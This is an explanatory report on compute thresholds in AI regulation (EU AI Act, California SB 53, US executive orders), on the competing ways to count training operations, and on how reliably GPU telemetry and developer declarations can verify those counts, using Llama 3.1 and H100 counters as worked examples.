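# Hardware counters and self-declaration as measures of AI compute, and how far they can be trusted

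## Why rules count operations, and who supplies the count

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The European Union and California use it to decide which developers owe special safety duties, and a US executive order did the same from 2023 to 2025. A regulator can get the number from the developer's own statement, or it can be calculated from activity counters that software reads on the chips. The regulated company usually controls the source in both cases, so the rule works only as well as outsiders can trust that company's figures.

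### Operations and rates

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve the output. Most of this work is adding and multiplying numbers with a fractional part. Each such addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and training compute is the total number of these operations in training. Some laws also count operations on whole numbers (integers), which would matter if developers switched to integer arithmetic for training.

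FLOP/s, with the stroke, is a rate: the number of operations a chip can execute per second. The two relate as distance does to speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of the A100, an AI chip from Nvidia with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s for the number format they consider. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip working at that speed for a week executes

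312 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 604,800 s ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

A developer would need about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or roughly 1,000 for a year, to reach the EU's figure of 10^25 operations. Reaching California's figure of 10^26 would take ten times as many. Real training runs need more chips than this because no chip runs at top speed all the time.

The US executive order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also required them to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, if its machines were in one data centre and connected by fast network links. A cluster of that size running at full speed would take about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations.

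An outsider could check the first of these two duties, reporting the rate, much more easily than the second, reporting the total. The rate is a property of the equipment, so an inspector who knows the chip model can work it out by counting chips. The total depends on how long the chips ran, how heavily they were used and which model they were training, which an inspector can't see by looking at server racks and has to learn from records.

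### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, wrote the early paper making the case for compute thresholds, which regulators had already adopted but few scholars had examined. They argued that training compute was the most suitable measure then available for identifying models that deserve a regulator's attention, and claimed only a modest role for it after that.

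The argument starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Smaller errors tend to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater potential for harm, through misuse or failures in a system that many people rely on. These relationships are only approximate, and Heim and Koessler call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". They therefore want a threshold to serve as an initial filter. Crossing it should trigger notification and closer study, and tests of the model's capabilities should then determine most of the precautions. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify the platforms that must assess their risks.

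A developer can estimate compute before training begins, from the model's planned structure and the amount of data, whereas those finer tests require an existing model. Companies already make such estimates because a large run uses tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars. A regulator can therefore attach duties to the training itself, such as protecting the model against theft during training.

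Compute also indicates how much a run costs. Using 2024 rental prices they considered optimistic, Heim and Koessler estimated that the chips would cost about $70 million for a run of 10^26 operations and about $7 million for one of 10^25. A high threshold therefore exempts startups and university groups. This protection weakens over time, since the amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips had been doubling about every 2.1 years.

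They also regard compute as easy to measure, though they concede that no standard method exists. They think the details are not critical because the compute behind the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, so an error of a factor of two amounts to six months' growth. Such an error is tolerable in a filter for the very largest models. It matters more to a developer whose model is near the threshold, because it decides whether the law applies.

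Two further advantages on their list bear on trust. The first is that outsiders can verify the number. A cloud provider, which rents out computers, can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the design of the customer's model or its data, so compute is easier to check discreetly than capabilities are. But this requires a provider that is separate from the developer, and a company that trains in its own data centre has none. Heim and Koessler describe confidential checks by various outside parties as the ideal.

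The measure is also hard to get around. With a given training method, a developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold ends up with a weaker model. This argument is persuasive for the compute a developer actually uses, but it does not apply to the compute a developer reports. A company that trains with 2 × 10^26 operations and reports half of that keeps the whole benefit of the training.

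Critics have mostly questioned the link between compute and risk. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that fixed thresholds may soon be obsolete. In response, Heim and Koessler accepted that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, but expected the relationship to shift gradually, giving regulators time to adjust.

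### The thresholds and their present status

Three thresholds have shaped the debate.

| Rule | Training compute above which it applies | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) | Signed 30 October 2023, rescinded 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 floating-point operations | In force, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
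| California Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Enacted 29 September 2025, first yearly review of its definitions due by 1 January 2027 |

The American order is no longer in force. President Trump signed its closest successor, Executive Order 14409, in June 2026. It provides for a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities, rather than a measure of compute, to decide which models it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Companies take part voluntarily.

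The EU presumes that a model above 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, which brings duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, and it must amend the threshold when technology requires. It had not amended the threshold by 27 July 2026, the date of the text cited here. The rules on AI models became enforceable a few days later (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). In April, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the following months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Experts and EU governments were then urging the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

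California counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, covers anyone who has used enough compute on a frontier model to meet the threshold, or intends to, so a developer has to apply the definition to its own plans. Every year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, and must aim for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The legislature thus treated outside verification as a goal it had not yet reached. The information that the statute currently requires a developer to publish about a new frontier model does not include the number of operations.

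New York and Illinois have followed California's SB 53 with their own laws on frontier AI, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to verify what they disclose.

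The higher threshold has the opposite problem to the EU's. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude developer Anthropic, published the company's internal training data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic stated that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10^26 operations, and many of them considerably fewer. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, and added that the figure includes post-training, which California's definition also counts.

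Anthropic may still be a frontier developer under SB 53, because one model above the threshold is enough to qualify it. But a model at or below the threshold is not a frontier model under the statute, so releasing it does not trigger the duties that apply to frontier models. A threshold that lawmakers chose to cover models at the frontier can therefore miss some of them, and the developer itself supplies the compute figure that places these models below the threshold.

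### From the chip to the regulator

The operation count passes through several stages before it reaches a regulator. It starts on the chip, where performance counters, which are small registers and sensors, record activity while the chip works. Monitoring software on the same machine reads them at intervals, producing a stream of readings called telemetry. The party that runs the chips, called the operator, may be either the developer or a cloud company that rents machines to the developer. The operator's systems collect and store the readings and other usage records.

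In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose public reporting by AI companies. In the later stages, each company would keep a database of everything its chips do. Each entry would record the type of work, the user, the kind of chip, the model and data involved, and the time used in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour). The company would then weight the different kinds of chip, sort the entries into categories and publish the totals.

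Usage logs record time, so applying a law that counts operations requires converting hours into operations. If a log shows 100,000 hours on A100 chips, those chips would have executed about 1.1 × 10^23 operations at top speed, but only about 4.5 × 10^22 at 40 per cent of top speed. The first result is above the old American threshold for biological models and the second is below it. At present, the developer normally supplies the percentage and decides which log entries belong to the training of which model.

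The end result is a declaration, the developer's or operator's own statement of how much compute it used and for what. Some declarations are voluntary. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* contains figures on how the company divides its compute and a plan to give independent evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk teams have. If the company carries out the plan, those evaluators could examine the data behind the published figures, whereas most readers of a declaration see only the final total.

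The verifier is the outside party that wants to know how much compute a developer used, which might be a regulator, an auditor, a rival company that has agreed to the same limit, or another state under a treaty. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as the ability of developers or third parties to check claims about AI systems, and lists verifying compute workloads among the problems that still need technical work. The paper also notes that the most direct remedy, monitoring built into the hardware, could expose people who use the same chips for legitimate purposes to unreasonable surveillance.

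For foreign developers who rented American computing, the executive order sought reports from the seller instead of the developer. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines for very large training runs. A cloud company has interests of its own, such as keeping the customer, but it would not take on the duties that a high count would impose on the developer.

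Without such a third party, a verifier has to rely on counter readings and declarations. Readings record what a chip did but little about the purpose, which the developer describes in its own words in a declaration. The two are often not independent evidence, because the developer may have calculated its declaration from the same readings that a verifier would use to check it. In that case, the two would agree even if the operator had altered the readings.

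A developer just under a threshold avoids the duties that apply above it, and a state that underreports its compute can keep training past an agreed limit. Every rule in the table, and any treaty that uses the same measure, therefore depends on whether a verifier can trust a counter reading or declaration supplied by a party that may gain from a lower number.

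## What counts as an operation

Counter readings and declarations can differ even when nobody has falsified either, because "compute" can mean three different quantities. Algorithmic operations are the additions and multiplications that the mathematics of training requires, and they can be calculated from the size of the model and the amount of data. Hardware operations are those the chips execute, including repeated work and work whose results the developer discards. Peak capacity multiplied by time is the number of operations the chips could have executed at top speed during the hours they were assigned to the training.

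For most runs, the algorithmic figure is the smallest and the peak figure is by far the largest. The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation used for training", which could describe either algorithmic or hardware operations. It describes peak capacity poorly, because the peak figure counts time when chips are idle. But an outsider who knows only how many chips a developer had, and for how long, can calculate only the peak figure.

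### Six operations per parameter per token

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic operations with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that software splits the training text into. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls this the standard approximation and applies it to more than a dozen models.

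The six comes from counting the operations that training performs with a single parameter for each token. Most parameters are weights, numbers by which the model multiplies its inputs. In the forward pass, which turns the text into a prediction, the chip multiplies each weight by one incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which makes 2 operations per token.

The backward pass then works out how to change the weights to improve the prediction. For each weight, it calculates how strongly the error depends on the weight itself, which determines the adjustment. It also calculates how strongly the error depends on the input that the weight multiplies, which is used in the preceding layer's calculation. Each result takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass takes 4 operations per weight and the whole cycle takes 6. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs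 has a million weights, so training it on one token takes about 6 million operations.

Adjusting the weights takes a few more operations per weight, but this happens once per batch of text, not once per token. Meta used batches of 16 million tokens for its largest Llama 3 model, so training performed nearly 100 million operations per weight before each adjustment, and the few for the adjustment itself add almost nothing to the total.

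The formula also depends on a convention for counting operations. AI researchers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, even though many chips do both in a single instruction. Someone who counted instructions would get half the total.

### Where the rule fails

In a sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so N should be the number of active parameters, as in *UberWeb*. Suppose a model with 600 billion parameters, 30 billion of them active, is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Using the total parameter count gives 5.4 × 10^25 operations, while the correct figure, using the active count, is 2.7 × 10^24. The error would put the model well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 when it is well below. An outsider who knows only the total size of a sparse model can therefore overestimate its training compute by a factor of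 20.

Freezing parameters causes a different error. When Meta added speech to Llama 3, it trained a new component while leaving the language model unchanged. A frozen weight is not updated, so it requires about 4 operations per token instead of 6. *UberWeb* defines N as the number of trainable parameters, so the frozen model would add nothing to the operation count, although every training example passes through it.

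The rule also leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in its context (the stretch of text it handles at once). These comparisons use numbers calculated from the text instead of stored weights, so N does not capture them, and their cost per token grows with the length of the context. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast chips can run language models, gives separate terms for attention in Llama 3. For each token in the forward pass they come to

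4 × layers × width × context length.

The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. With a context of 8,192 tokens, attention takes about 6.8 × 10^10 operations per token and the weights take 8.1 × 10^11, so attention adds about 8 per cent. With a context of 131,072 tokens, it adds about 134 per cent, and a rule that counts only the weights misses more than half of the operations. These percentages also depend on a convention, because they include comparisons between all tokens. A language model needs to compare each token only with earlier ones, and counting only those comparisons would roughly halve both percentages.

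Published estimates of training compute disagree. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, *UberWeb* gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) gives 9.46 × 10^23 from the same two inputs, 31 per cent more.

### One run, three quantities

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024, for outsiders to calculate its compute in several ways. Its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token. Meta's model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, covers all three sizes of the model and lists 30.84 million hours on H100 chips for the 405B model. NVIDIA, which makes the H100, gives its top speed as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

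The rule gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations,

which matches the total in Meta's report. Peak capacity multiplied by time gives

(3.084 × 10^7 hours) × 3,600 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

The number of hardware operations lies somewhere between these figures. Multiplying the chip-hours on the model card by the speed each chip reached in practice, about 400 trillion operations per second when Meta used 16,384 chips, gives an estimate of 4.4 × 10^25 operations. The estimate is rough because Meta calculated that speed from the algorithmic operations and the chips are unlikely to have sustained it for every hour listed.

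| What is counted for Llama 3.1 405B | Operations |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic operations, by the rule | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Algorithmic operations, from NVIDIA's figure per sequence | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Hardware operations, rough estimate | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| Peak capacity × time, 16-bit | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Peak capacity × time, 8-bit | 2.2 × 10^26 |

The second row uses a benchmarking guide in which NVIDIA states that training this model takes 2.17 × 10^16 operations for a sequence of 8,192 tokens. That is 9 per cent more than the rule gives, and attention accounts for nearly all the difference.

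Every figure in the table is above the EU's threshold. The run is well below a threshold of 10^26 by either count of operations, however, but above it by peak capacity. An inspector who multiplied chip-hours by the chips' specified speed would conclude that Meta might have crossed the 10^26 threshold, and Meta could truthfully reply that it had used little more than a third of that capacity.

Utilisation, the share of peak capacity that a run uses, connects these quantities, but it also has more than one definition. Model FLOP utilisation counts algorithmic operations, and hardware FLOP utilisation counts hardware operations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports model FLOP utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent, depending on the number of chips and the context length, but dividing the first row of the table by the fourth gives only about 35 per cent.

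This gap has innocent explanations. At 400 trillion operations per second, 3.8 × 10^25 operations would take 26.3 million chip-hours, 4.5 million fewer than Meta lists. Counting the operations used for attention accounts for about half of the difference. The rest could have been spent on restarts, idle time, fine-tuning or a later training stage with longer contexts, but the model card gives only a single total.

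### Repeated work

The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing all of them takes a great deal of memory. Many developers therefore have the chips discard some of these results and calculate them again later, a technique known as recomputation or activation checkpointing. Repeating the whole forward pass once adds 2 operations per parameter per token, so the hardware executes 8 where the mathematics requires 6.

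*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10^25 operations when its chips executed 1.5 × 10^25. The declaration is accurate as a count of algorithmic operations, and a reading of 1.5 × 10^25 would also be accurate as a count of executed operations. The size of the gap is illustrative. Repeating the full forward pass once would raise the total to only about 1.33 × 10^25, so the rest would have to come from further repetition or other extra work.

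The amount of recomputation in a run depends on its engineering. Meta's engineers reduced memory use enough to avoid it while training on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so the hardware and algorithmic figures should be close for most of that run. The chips still had to repeat work after crashes, because a training program saves its state only at intervals and restarts from the last saved state. Meta's list of interruptions includes 148 from faulty chips and 54 from software bugs.

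A developer that knows its model and its data can easily calculate model FLOP utilisation. Scher and Thiergart note that hardware FLOP utilisation is easier for a verifier to measure, because model FLOP utilisation requires knowing how many tokens the model processed. Developers and verifiers therefore tend to start from different quantities. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could fit forbidden computation into the gap between these quantities, which is 5 × 10^24 operations in their example.

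### Number formats and integers

A chip can store a number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8. Shorter numbers take less circuitry to multiply and less time to move. An H100's top speed doubles to 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers. At top speed, 10^26 operations take about 28 million H100-hours with 16-bit numbers and 14 million with 8-bit, so at the same hourly rental price the 8-bit run costs half as much.

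Thresholds set in operations ignore this difference. A developer that switches formats but keeps the same model and data must declare the same number of algorithmic operations, although it may need only about half the chip-time. If it spends the savings on more training, it reaches the threshold on a smaller budget than legislators expected. An 8-bit operation is also less precise than a 16-bit one, and it isn't obvious that the law should treat them as equal.

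The upper bound a verifier can calculate from chip-hours depends on the number format. In the chip-hours listed on Meta's model card, the chips could have performed up to 2.2 × 10^26 operations if they had worked entirely in 8-bit numbers. A percentage of peak speed is also ambiguous without the format, since 400 trillion operations per second is 40 per cent of an H100's 16-bit peak but 20 per cent of its 8-bit peak. Many runs also mix formats. Meta, for example, trained mainly in 16-bit numbers but used 32-bit numbers to add up the corrections to the weights.

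Another way to count operations is to weight each one by the length of its numbers in bits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on verifying international AI agreements, notes that an agreement could set its limit in FLOP, in FLOP/s or in other measures such as total processing performance. American export controls use total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either 16 or 8 bits, because halving the bits doubles its speed. This measure describes a chip, so a limit on training would need a version summed over time.

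The EU's threshold, unlike the American and Californian ones, leaves out integer operations. Read literally, it would give a count of zero for training done entirely with integers, however large the run. California's wording includes integer operations, but leaves unclear whether that covers the integer arithmetic chips use for bookkeeping, such as computing memory addresses. The legislature presumably meant only the arithmetic of the model itself, but a counter that recorded every integer instruction would include the bookkeeping.

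### Which training belongs in the total

All of these calculations depend on agreement about where training begins and ends, but modern development has many stages, several of which use other models.

*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends counting by default all computation that contributes directly to changes in the deployed model's parameters, with exclusions allowed under stated criteria. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) have an annex with separate parts on what to estimate and how to estimate it. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the guidelines also use the test of direct contribution and include pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

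Whether failed runs count depends on the word "directly". An abandoned model contributes nothing to the parameters of its successor, so its compute would be left out of the total even if the developer learned a great deal from the failure. Small experiments raise the same issue. Before training its largest model, Meta trained a series of test models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations each. The largest of these used less than a thirtieth of one per cent of the compute in the final run. It is harder to classify a run that goes wrong halfway, after which the developer returns to an earlier saved state and continues with different settings. The discarded steps changed the model's parameters, but the final version doesn't include those changes.

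Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. Meta used more than 25 million synthetic examples to fine-tune Llama 3.1. If each had 1,000 tokens and the largest model generated them all, this would have taken about 2 × 10^22 operations, a negligible addition to Llama 3.1's training compute. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 per cent of the model's pre-training compute, which it calls a relatively extreme case. Developers also discard much of the text their models generate, and a company may struggle to identify which operations produced the text it kept.

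Distillation makes a bigger difference. In this method, a small "student" model learns to imitate the detailed outputs of a larger "teacher". *Scaling with Collapse* gives three totals for Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters: 1.34 × 10^24 operations for the student alone, 2.46 × 10^24 with the teacher's forward passes, and 5.80 × 10^24 with the teacher's training as well. The last increase almost exactly matches the paper's figure for training the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which apparently stands in for the teacher. The largest total is more than four times the smallest. But if every student's total included the teacher's training, a developer that distilled ten small models from one large one would count the same operations ten times.

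In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Producing an attempt requires only forward passes, at about 2 operations per parameter per token, while learning from it takes the usual 6. If a model makes eight attempts of equal length at each problem and learns from one, generating the attempts takes 16 units of compute and learning takes 6, so the total is 22 if generation counts and 6 if it doesn't. Often a separate reward model assigns the scores, which also takes compute to train and run.

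Finally, developers now update their models so often that Erben and colleagues find it increasingly difficult to tell a new model from a modified version of an old one. A cumulative total needs a starting point, and the developer usually decides which release counts as a new model.

### One sum or several

Epoch AI argued in a 2025 essay, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, that adding these stages together gives a misleading figure even if everyone agrees on which stages to count. When the EU drafted its law, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, and the total was a reasonable guide to what a model could do. Now an operation used for reasoning training, in which a model learns to work through problems at length, can improve capabilities far more than one used for further pre-training.

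Their main example compares two OpenAI models on a test of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent, and o1-high, a reasoning model that they believe OpenAI built on GPT-4o, scored 77 per cent. They estimate that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The comparison overstates the effect of the training, because o1-high also uses more compute on each answer. The link between the two models is also a guess. A second example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, has a firmer basis. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent with reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

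They argue that raising or lowering the threshold would not solve this. A regulator could keep adjusting for better algorithms if pre-training were still the only stage that mattered, but nobody knows how much each newer method adds or how the methods interact, so there is no good way to weight them. Google has a commercial interest in how regulators count compute, which is a reason to check the argument but doesn't make it wrong. Epoch AI itself simply adds pre-training and post-training compute in its public estimates.

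The best reply is Heim and Koessler's point that a threshold is only an initial filter. The essay itself concedes that the most capable models will probably continue to come from the largest compute budgets. Erben and colleagues would similarly use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they consider the other available measures worse for that purpose.

This reply is convincing for ranking models that developers train in similar ways. It is weaker for a fixed threshold such as 10^26 operations, which most of Anthropic's frontier models never crossed. It is also weaker for distilled models, whose own training may take little compute because training someone else's model took a lot.

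Setting a separate limit for each stage of training would avoid the need to weight operations by stage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit post-training runs above 10^23 operations, including runs on models trained before the agreement. Because this limit applies only to the added training, a small but effective addition would not be obscured by a large pre-training total. The parties would still have to agree on where pre-training stops, and developers increasingly blur that boundary.

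### What a discrepancy can mean

Suppose a developer declares 3.8 × 10^25 operations for a run like Llama 3.1, and a verifier calculates 4.4 × 10^25 from chip records. Both can be honest, because the developer applied the usual rule to its model and data, while the verifier also counted attention, repeated work and anything else the chips ran during that time. If they also disagreed about how to count different number formats or synthetic data, the gap could be several times wider, so a gap alone is not evidence of a false declaration.

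The verifier still can't ignore differences of this size. The gap in this example is 6 × 10^24 operations, more than half of the EU's threshold for an entire model. The verifier would have to ask the developer to explain it by giving the number of active parameters, the context lengths, the amount of recomputation, the number formats and the stages included in the total. Each of these has a predictable effect on the count. If a large difference remained after the verifier had allowed for all of them, it would be much stronger grounds for suspicion than the original gap, provided the developer's answers were true.

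## What the counters on an AI chip record

The chip records a verifier can request contain percentages, clock speeds, power readings and sometimes counts for single programs. They don't include the number of operations in a training run, so someone has to calculate it from these readings. On NVIDIA's chips, the readings come from three sets of software, which differ greatly in how much they report and how much they slow the machine.

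### Three kinds of reading

A chip trains a model by running a long series of small programs called kernels. Each kernel does one step, such as multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers). An H100 splits this work among 132 processing blocks called streaming multiprocessors. Each block contains tensor cores, circuits built for matrix multiplication, and slower general-purpose units for everything else. In one clock cycle, a block's tensor cores can execute 4,096 operations on 16-bit numbers, while its general-purpose units can execute 256 on 32-bit numbers.

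| Software | What it returns | Burden on the running program |
|---|---|---|
| NVML | Telemetry for the whole chip, such as power, temperature and memory use | Too small to notice |
| DCGM | Activity ratios: the share of cycles in which a given unit was active | Low |
| Nsight Compute, CUPTI | Counts of instructions and other events, down to single kernels | Often very large |

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine signals from the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) once a second: utilisation of the chip and of its memory, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received over the link to the rest of the computer. None of the nine is a count of operations. Some NVML values aren't measurements. According to NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, the reported fan speed is the intended speed, which stays the same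 if something blocks the fan.

The Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) comes closer to measuring arithmetic. Its most useful reading here is tensor activity, which NVIDIA's *Profiling* defines as the fraction of cycles in which the tensor pipe, the path that feeds the tensor cores, was active. The value is an average over an interval, which is one second by default and can't be shorter than a tenth of a second. A reading of 20 per cent could mean that a fifth of the blocks were active the whole time, that all of them were active a fifth of the time, or some mixture. The total number of operations is the same in each case. But the reading does not identify the kernel responsible, so it can't show whether the arithmetic was for training.

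Nsight Compute, a tool for speeding up code, can attribute counts to a kernel and separate tensor operations by number format. Such tools read the counters through an interface called CUPTI. According to the forum post *reverse engineering the memory layout of gpu inference*, CUPTI gives only coarse totals, such as how often a multiprocessor loaded data from memory, with no breakdown by address.

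AMD's *Power Queries* describes an average-power reading and a running total of energy. Google and Amazon show customers who rent their AI chips, the TPU and Trainium, how busy the chips' cores are. Google has published utilisation figures for training on its TPU v4, but it calculated the number of operations from the models' structure, so those figures do not test the chip's counters. The accuracy studies below cover NVIDIA's chips and ordinary processors, and their results may not apply to these other AI chips.

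### Why "GPU utilisation" does not measure operations

Most monitoring screens take their GPU utilisation figure from NVML. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of the last sample period during which at least one kernel was running. The period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second, depending on the chip.

A single small kernel is therefore enough for NVML to show 100 per cent utilisation. If that kernel occupied one of an H100's 132 multiprocessors for an hour while the others stood idle, DCGM's measure of multiprocessor activity would show less than 1 per cent. Multiplying the NVML figure by the chip's peak speed would overestimate the number of operations by a factor of at least 132.

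Multiprocessor activity doesn't measure arithmetic either, because DCGM counts a multiprocessor as active when it has a group of threads assigned to it. NVIDIA notes that this includes threads waiting for data from memory. Large training runs spend a lot of time waiting for memory or for other chips, so both figures can be high while the tensor cores do little.

### From activity to operations

Tensor activity is a better starting point. Take an H100 with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, whose tensor cores are active 40 per cent of the time for one hour:

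(9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × 3,600 s ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 operations.

About 70 million such chip-hours would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. This conversion depends on several assumptions, some of which fail in ordinary use.

The most important concerns the clock. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a study by NVIDIA engineers, show where the peak comes from:

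132 blocks × 4,096 operations per cycle × 1.83 × 10^9 cycles per second ≈ 9.89 × 10^14.

The simple calculation holds only when the tensor cores run at 1,830 megahertz, their maximum for these formats. A chip slows its clock to stay within its power and heat limits. While one H100 multiplied large matrices continuously, its clock ranged from about 1,201 to 1,558 megahertz and averaged 1,352. At that average, an hour at 40 per cent activity comes to 1.05 × 10^18 operations, a quarter less than the simple calculation gives.

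The engineers therefore multiply tensor activity by the ratio of the actual clock to the tensor cores' maximum clock, and call the product Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU). The rest of an H100 can run at 1,980 megahertz, but using that figure as the maximum makes the result about 8 per cent too low.

In a ten-second test in NVIDIA's manual, an A100 executed about 253 trillion operations per second while DCGM showed tensor activity of 93 per cent. The A100's peak is 312 trillion, so 93 per cent would mean 290 trillion, which is 15 per cent more than it executed. A reduced clock speed would explain the gap, but the manual doesn't give the clock speed.

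Number formats can cause a larger error. The tensor reading records active cycles regardless of format. If the H100 used 8-bit numbers, which it processes twice as fast, it would perform 2.8 × 10^18 operations in the same hour at 40 per cent. When Pedersen and colleagues studied a training run that mixed three formats on 6,144 of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips, they had to calculate an average peak from the share of operations in each format. Their activity readings could not show those shares, so a verifier would have to get them from a profiler or the operator.

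An active cycle can also include wasted work. Chips multiply matrices in blocks of fixed size, called tiles, and fill incomplete tiles with zeros. For large matrices whose dimensions were multiples of 128, the hardware executed on average 2 to 3 per cent more operations than the mathematics required, and at most about 9 per cent more. For very small matrices, the excess could be more than 50 per cent. Operations on this padding belong in a count of hardware operations but not in a count of algorithmic ones.

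The tensor reading excludes the general-purpose units, but these matter much less because matrix multiplication makes up 99.8 per cent of the operations in a layer of a transformer, the design behind most language models. They would matter more if a developer moved to a design with less matrix multiplication.

Finally, the readings have to cover every chip for the whole run. DCGM and NVIDIA's programmer tools need the same counters, so engineers often pause DCGM while they look for a fault, which blanks every profiling reading managed by the same DCGM service. Some chips can't record all activity ratios at once, so DCGM switches between groups of counters and estimates the rest, and it can return zeros if someone requests readings too often. The tensor reading averages over 30 seconds at most, so collecting it less often than that leaves gaps.

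GPM, a newer part of NVML, avoids some of these gaps. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* that its metrics come from counters that add up activity continuously, so they include short bursts. The researchers also saw no conflict with other tools. But users can't retrieve the raw counts, only the percentages that NVIDIA's software calculates from them.

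### Accuracy when nobody cheats

*Can Hardware Performance Counters Be Trusted?* (Weaver and McKee, 2008) compared the instruction counts recorded when standard test programs ran on nine kinds of ordinary processor. Counts for the same program varied by up to about 1 per cent between runs, and small changes to the set-up cut the variation below 0.002 per cent. Weaver, Terpstra and Moore (2013) later found that many counters on such processors still gave varying or inflated totals under strict control. One cause was that counters added an extra instruction when an interrupt briefly switched the processor to another task. Errors this small would hardly matter to a compute threshold. A bigger problem with AI chips is that the usual readings are activity ratios rather than instruction counts.

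Pedersen and colleagues tested those ratios by running 500 matrix multiplications of known size for each of seven combinations of chip and number format. OFU was typically 1 to 2 percentage points above the true utilisation, mostly because of padding. They then measured the padding with Nsight Compute and corrected for it, which brought at least 95 per cent of the results in every combination within 2 points of the true figure. For a chip at 40 per cent utilisation, an error of 2 points is a twentieth of the count. On a run of 10^26 operations that would be 5 × 10^24, though random errors would largely cancel over a long run, leaving only consistent bias.

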